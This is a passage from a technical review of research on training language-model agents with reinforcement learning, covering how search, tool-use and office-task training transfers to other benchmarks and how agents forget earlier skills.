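Hao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on these questions. They rewarded it only when its next function call exactly matched the reference and its reasoning followed the required format. On BFCL version 4, its web search score rose from 3.00 to 16.00 and its memory score from 10.75 to 24.84.

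Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of the same method with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *FunReason-MT Technical Report*. They reported scores after supervised fine-tuning as well as after reinforcement learning, and split the search and memory tests into parts.

| BFCL version 4 test | Untrained | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, average | 5.00 | 9.00 | 16.00 |
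| Web search, with snippets | 4.00 | 12.00 | 20.00 |
| Web search, without snippets | 6.00 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| Memory, average | 12.69 | 10.97 | 14.19 |
| Memory, key-value store | 11.61 | 1.29 | 5.81 |
| Memory, vector store | 11.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Memory, running summary | 14.84 | 31.61 | 36.77 |

Both training stages helped with web search, and reinforcement learning contributed more. When the search results had no snippets, and so gave the agent less information, only reinforcement learning raised the score. This is good evidence that function-calling practice can improve some search skills, because Xu and colleagues describe their training data as unrelated to web search and memory.

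The memory results are less encouraging. The average score rose slightly, but only because the agent became much better at using one kind of storage, a running summary. Its score fell by half with a key-value store, which saves each item under a label, and to zero with a vector store, which finds items by similarity of meaning. Training on thousands of tools therefore did not guarantee that the agent could use every new one.

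The two web search gains, of 11 and 13 points, should not count as independent confirmations because the studies share many authors and use nearly the same method. Both agents still failed 84% of the web search tests after training. Their starting scores were so low that part of the improvement may have come from learning to write valid calls or finish tasks, and neither study measured how often the untrained model failed for those reasons.

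Hao and colleagues list four other function-calling agents, which other groups built from the same Llama model. Three improved less and one got worse. The untrained model scored 3.0 on web search, while ToolACE-2-8B scored 8.5, two others scored 6.5 and 4.0, and CoALM-8B scored zero. The effect of function-calling practice on search seems to depend heavily on the training tasks.

### Training on simulated office work

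Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, study an agent trained on work tasks instead of search questions. They work for Surge AI, which builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such environments are useful. Their environment, CoreCraft, simulates customer support at an online seller of computer parts. It contains more than 2,500 records, including orders, products, warranties and support tickets, and gives the agent 23 tools.

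Searching is a large part of this work, and even strong models do it badly. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every order for a product in November. The search tool, which returns at most ten results at a time, returned ten orders going back only to November 18, and the model reported them as the complete list. In another task, a customer had a problem with a monitor, and GPT-5.2 searched for general advice about monitors instead of looking up the customer's order and then searching for that exact monitor. An agent trained on multi-hop questions might avoid the second mistake, because it has practiced finding one fact and using it to search for the next. Questions with a single answer give it less practice in checking that a list of results is complete.

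Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks using a version of GRPO. The reward was the fraction of an expert-written rubric that the final response satisfied. After one pass through the tasks, the model's score on 150 new CoreCraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The researchers then tested the model on three outside benchmarks, including Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks in 32 applications.

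| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | Trained on CoreCraft (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, simple calls | 91.5 | 93.5 | 2.0 |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0 | 95.5 | 4.5 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 | 6.8 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 | 7.4 |

The largest gain is on τ²-bench's retail tasks, which also involve customer support for a shop, so the agent had practiced similar work. Toolathlon is a stronger test of transfer because its tasks include managing servers and grading students' assignments. The agent solved about seven more Toolathlon tasks per run. It also became more reliable, solving 19 tasks in all three runs instead of 10. It averaged 33.2 turns instead of 27.9, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration and checking.

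These results show that reinforcement learning in a single environment can improve a large model's general tool use. This makes DeepSeek's negative result harder to explain by model size alone and suggests that the content of the training tasks matters. Customer support requires an agent to apply policies, combine records and complete several steps in order, while most search questions require only a fact. Mehta and colleagues credit the realism, diversity and quality of their environment, but they did not test a simpler version of it or train the same model on search questions for comparison, so the cause of the transfer remains uncertain.

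### The same tool in a new subject

For comparison, experiments with code have tested whether skills transfer to new subjects when the tool stays the same. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. They then tested the models on GPQA's science questions, on TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems, and on WebInstruct, whose subjects range from physics to philosophy. In a chemistry problem, for example, an agent can use code to calculate the pressures of a mixture of gases, just as it would use code to solve an equation in mathematics.

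| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained, no tool | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 44.7 |
| 7B, untrained, with code | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| 7B, trained on mathematics, with code | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 53.2 |
| 32B, untrained, no tool | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 51.8 |
| 32B, untrained, with code | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 | 46.6 |
| 32B, trained on mathematics, with code | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 62.0 |

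The trained models scored about 15 points higher on average than untrained models with the same code tool. But the tool had lowered the untrained models' scores by 5 to 6 points, so more than a third of the gain came from recovering that loss. Compared with untrained models working without code, the trained models gained 8.5 points at 7 billion parameters and 10.2 at 32 billion. The baseline is also imperfect, because Chen and colleagues describe the untrained models as instruct versions but say their own training starts from base models.

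These gains are larger than the average gain from SearchQA to other environments, but the test tasks differed much less from the training tasks. The agent used the same tool and call format and gave the same kind of short answer, and some of the test questions were mathematical. On GPQA, the test with the least mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter agent beat the untrained model without tools by only 3.2 points.

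## Training choices that widen transfer or cause forgetting

Xi and colleagues found that training in one environment could help in a second and hurt in a third, but they did not set out to explain why. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the developers of Iris, looked for features of training that predict whether it helps or hurts in other environments. They did not train on search questions, so their findings apply only indirectly to search agents. Two later studies trained models on search tasks and measured forgetting, the loss of abilities a model already had.

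### Losses after training in one environment

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck. They trained for 150 steps with each of three random seeds and averaged the last four checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

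The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. The "practiced" model had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The "fine-tuned" model also learned from expert SciWorld attempts, mixed with the practiced model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

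| Starting model | Further training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | None | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Practiced | ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| Practiced | WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | – |
| Practiced | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | – |
| Fine-tuned | None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuned | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
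| Fine-tuned | WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Fine-tuned | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuned | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every agent improved in the environment it was trained in, but 16 of the 18 held-out scores fell. The practiced model lost more than half its ALFWorld score after training in WebShop, and more than half its WebShop score after training in ALFWorld or Sokoban. The other two held-out scores, both on Sokoban, rose by at most 1.5 points.

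### Two predictors of the damage

The losses varied with the training environment. The fine-tuned model lost an average of 2.2 points on held-out tasks after training on SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld. Similarity between tasks does not explain this order. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld far more than it resembles Sokoban, yet the SciWorld score was higher after training on Sokoban (13.0) than on ALFWorld (10.0).

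Liu and colleagues propose two other explanations. One is the amount of information in each observation, because an agent that reads a lot of text has to learn to pick out what matters. The other is planning complexity, because long tasks give practice in breaking down a goal and correcting mistakes. They measured information as the average number of characters per observation, and planning complexity as the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps, the limit. Both averages come from 128 attempts per environment by the fine-tuned model.

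| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average steps | Average held-out loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

The two best environments score high on both measures, while WebShop has short tasks and ALFWorld has short observations. But four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

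The planning measure also depends heavily on how often the model fails. Suppose an agent solves two of ten tasks in 10 steps each and fails the other eight, which count as 50 steps each. Its average is (2 × 10 + 8 × 50) / 10, or 42 steps. An environment can therefore seem to need long plans just because this model often fails in it.

How much an agent learns affects how much it forgets, but does not explain the whole difference between agents. ALFWorld training produced the largest gain in its own environment (61 points) and SciWorld training the smallest (20). To test whether the size of the gain mattered, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for 300 steps, until it had gained 68 points. Its average held-out loss rose to 4.7 points, still less than the ALFWorld agent's 6.7. The longer training also removed the Sokoban agent's lead over the ALFWorld agent on SciWorld (9.7 against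 10.0), which was the task most like ALFWorld and the only test where the ALFWorld agent had been clearly behind.

### Adding irrelevant details

Researchers can easily lengthen an environment's observations but can't easily change how much planning it requires. Liu and colleagues added text irrelevant to the goal, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, in a random half of the training attempts. They left the tasks, actions and rewards unchanged. The table gives average scores on the held-out tests.

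| Starting model | Trained on | Before training | Standard training | With irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Practiced | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Practiced | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuned | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Fine-tuned | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Fine-tuned | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The extra text raised all six averages by 1 to 5 points and had little effect on what the agents learned in their own environments. (For the practiced model, the paper reports relative improvements of 33% to 43%, but the figures calculated from its scores are 20% to 30%.) Every average still stayed below its starting value, so the method reduced forgetting but did not produce positive transfer.

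Liu and colleagues consider this proof that richer observations cause better generalization. But the added text also made the observations more varied, and the variety may have helped, as it did when other researchers varied tool descriptions during training. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would separate the two explanations. They also suggest adding a WebShop page, shown on a monitor in the ALFWorld house. An agent that trains with such pages has already seen text from the WebShop test, so a gain on that test would be weaker evidence of generalization.

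The equivalent for a search agent would be to mix irrelevant passages into the search results. Ordinary retrieval already returns some irrelevant passages, so the benefit might be smaller.

### Written reasoning

All these agents wrote out their reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues also trained agents that produced only actions, and some of them did far worse on held-out tests. After ALFWorld training, the fine-tuned model scored 30.5 in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0 without. After SciWorld training, it scored 19.8 in ALFWorld with reasoning and 6.2 without.

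The effect was not universal. Of 17 held-out comparisons, 13 favored reasoning and four did not. WebShop training left a better Sokoban score without reasoning for both starting models, for example 17.8 against 12.8 for the practiced one. (The paper describes some losses as larger than 200%, apparently because it divides the extra loss by the original loss.)

Reasoning did not reliably help in the training environment. The model trained in ALFWorld gained 51 points there without reasoning and 47 with it. Liu and colleagues think an agent trained without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. But these agents had to act without reasoning during the tests too, and the study doesn't report the starting models' scores under that condition. Some of the gap may therefore come from the lack of reasoning during the tests rather than from what the agents learned.

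Removing written reasoning from a search agent can look harmless on the usual tests. When Xu and colleagues stopped asking for it, their Search-R1 agent scored about 2 points higher on short-answer questions. Nobody has checked whether the same change makes the agent worse in a different environment.

### Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Comparing the two starting models also shows how earlier fine-tuning affects later forgetting. The fine-tuning examples covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. The table gives the relative change in each held-out score during reinforcement learning.

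| RL training | Test | In the fine-tuning examples? | Practiced model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −56% | −11% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −21% | −9% |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | −56% | −20% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −58% | −22% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +12% | −30% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +2% | −36% |

Fine-tuning protected the environments it covered but left the other one more vulnerable. (A second table in the paper gives larger ALFWorld-to-WebShop losses, 69% and 54%, but the direction is the same.) The protection did not require good examples, since the ALFWorld and WebShop examples were the model's own attempts, including failures.

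The harm to Sokoban performance appeared only during reinforcement learning. Right after fine-tuning, the model scored 14.1 there, slightly above the practiced model's 12.5, so a developer who tested for side effects at that point would have missed the harm. Still, Sokoban is the only uncovered environment, and the losses are just 4 to 5 points on a low score.

Many of the strongest search agents are fine-tuned on example searches before reinforcement learning. If these results carry over, this fine-tuning helps preserve the ability to search and to do any other task in the examples, but risks weakening performance on tasks outside them. The DR Tulu experiments are consistent with the benefit, since short-answer scores fell when Shao and colleagues left short-answer examples out of the fine-tuning mixture.

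### What the predictors suggest about search questions

Nobody has measured either predictor for search questions, so applying them is an inference. Search results contain a lot of text, much of it irrelevant, so multi-hop training should score high on information. Its planning demands are low, since most questions take two to four hops and agents often stop after two searches. WebShop is the closest match among the four environments, and it caused the second-largest losses. Long browsing questions combine rich observations with dozens of steps, so training on them should do less damage to other skills.

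The step count could be misleading because about a third of the training questions used by Zhao and colleagues lacked evidence in the usual Wikipedia index. Each failure on such a question would count as an attempt of maximum length, so the missing evidence would raise the measured planning complexity without giving the agent practice in planning.

Short observations do not rule out transfer either. Harness-1 shows its agent a condensed list of results, and the agent still improved greatly on held-out search benchmarks.

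### Why Xi and colleagues found more gains

Xi and colleagues measured mostly positive transfer with a similar algorithm. Both studies trained agents in WebShop and ALFWorld, and in both, WebShop training lowered the ALFWorld score. The drop was 2.4 points for Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, and 15.0 and 4.9 points for the other study's two Llama starting models. ALFWorld training raised the WebShop score by 5.7 points in Xi and colleagues' experiment but lowered it by 19.2 and 7.8 points in the other study.

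The starting models probably explain much of this disagreement. Llama could hardly do anything in WebShop until Liu and colleagues trained it there for 20 steps. After ALFWorld training, it still scored 15.2 in WebShop, well above its starting score, so it had lost skills it had recently learned. Xi and colleagues' Qwen model had no such recent learning to lose, and it could still pick up basic skills, such as writing valid actions, that the trained Llama model already had. Xi and colleagues' experiments with two training environments support this explanation, because some gains disappeared when the agent had already trained in another environment.

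Scoring may also contribute. Xi and colleagues gave partial credit in WebShop, so an agent could raise its score by buying a slightly better product, while Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes. The model families may differ too, but no one has trained both in the same environments. None of this explains why the practiced model's ALFWorld score fell so far, since it had no special practice there.

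Newer search agents start from models that can already use many tools, so search training may put more existing skills at risk than it did in early agents such as Search-R1.

### Why reinforcement learning usually forgets less than imitation

Reinforcement learning still tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and programming. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost a lot.

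The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's behavior on the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task:

distance = sum over outputs of p₀ × log(p₀ / p)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability of an output and p is the trained model's. Suppose the original model issues query A 60% of the time and query B 20% of the time, and guesses without searching the other 20%. Both queries work. Reinforcement learning might raise their probabilities to 72% and 24%, keeping their 3:1 ratio, while imitating a teacher that usually issues B might change them to 24% and 72%. The agent searches 96% of the time in both cases, but the distance is about 0.18 in the first and 0.62 in the second.

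In a small image-recognition experiment, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of method. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. The size of the change in the model's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

Reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model because it trains on-policy, on outputs the model has just produced. It can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward outputs it would never have written. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from learning from wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning does not use, but their results showed that it comes from on-policy data. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved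 like supervised fine-tuning.

Imitation can cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's behavior, and the model forgot less when fine-tuned on those labels.

*Retaining by Doing* (Howard Chen and colleagues) also credits on-policy data, according to *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It adds that reinforcement learning is mode-seeking, meaning it concentrates on some good outputs, while imitation aims to cover every output in its examples.

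These explanations only compare the two methods, and reinforcement learning can still change a model a lot. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL and other vision-language models on one subject at a time. After GRPO training on medical images, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's score on counting objects fell from 82.5% to 26.9%. In other runs, the average score hid such losses because gains on reasoning benchmarks offset them. Peng and colleagues trained larger Qwen3-VL models as search agents but reported only search benchmarks, so similar losses could have gone unnoticed.

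### Questions that a search agent stops answering

In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting during search training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA for 500 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and tested all 100 on the same validation questions. The final checkpoint answered 2,808 questions correctly, but 4,553 questions were answered correctly by at least three checkpoints. The final checkpoint therefore failed on at least 1,745 questions that several earlier ones had got right. The researchers found similar gaps in four other domains, including WebShop and ALFWorld.

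Some of this apparent forgetting may be instability, since a small change in the weights can flip a borderline answer. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly at each of 100 checkpoints, it would have an 88% chance of answering correctly at least three times, without ever having reliably known how to answer it.

The proposed remedy uses earlier checkpoints as teachers. Training restarts from the best checkpoint, and the software picks as the teacher the earlier checkpoint that solves the most questions the current agent fails. The agent then learns from that teacher by on-policy distillation, which the Iris developers used, but only from its own failed attempts at questions the teacher solves more often than it does.

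| Model | Untrained | GRPO | With old checkpoints as teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.0 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.6 | 38.8 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 28.0 | 47.8 | 50.4 |

These scores are exact-match averages across seven question sets, from runs that trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on all five sets outside its training data, rising from 16.3 to 22.5 on MuSiQue, for example. But the remedy recovered only some of the questions the checkpoints had collectively solved, and it caused new losses. On 2,000 questions examined more closely, the Qwen3 model regained 60 and lost 45, a net gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

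Another method, which merges old checkpoints into a single teacher and continues reinforcement learning, came within half a point of this one on the two sets where Bian and colleagues compared them. How teachers are chosen may therefore matter less than reusing the checkpoints at all. Their results also suggest treating transfer scores from a single checkpoint with caution, since another checkpoint from the same run may solve a noticeably different set of tasks.

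### Abilities outside search

Kumar and colleagues measured, on a small scale, how search-related training affects other abilities. They used reinforcement learning to train two text-only models on search query extraction, which is only one part of a search agent's work. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved on the task from 74.0% to 85.0%. Its average on five unrelated benchmarks rose from 54.1% to 54.8%, but only because its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 9 points. The other four scores fell, by as much as 4.2% of the original score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The second model, Phi-tiny-MoE, lost at most 0.1% on any benchmark.

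Their remedy, content-free anchoring, adds a training penalty when the model's predictions on random text differ from those of the original model. Before training, the software generates 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens and records what the original model predicts after each token. The text doesn't have to relate to the skills the developer wants to keep, so nobody has to guess in advance which skills are at risk.

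With the anchors, Qwen's largest drop shrank from 4.2% to 2.7%, and it learned the search task equally well. Phi's largest drop went from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is probably noise, since Phi had almost no loss to recover. The benefit was much larger for the vision-language models. Across nine combinations of model size and subject, the worst drop on any benchmark was 9.1% with anchors. Every other kind of training that the researchers ran on all nine lost at least 36% on some benchmark, except a version of their method that used real examples as anchors.

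Kumar and colleagues also explain that random anchors prevent accidental changes, but not changes that the new task rewards. When they trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose answer was always "D", it became biased toward "D" on other tests. A search agent's reluctance to say "I don't know" may be a problem of this kind, because an exact-match reward encourages guessing. Fixing that probably requires a different reward.
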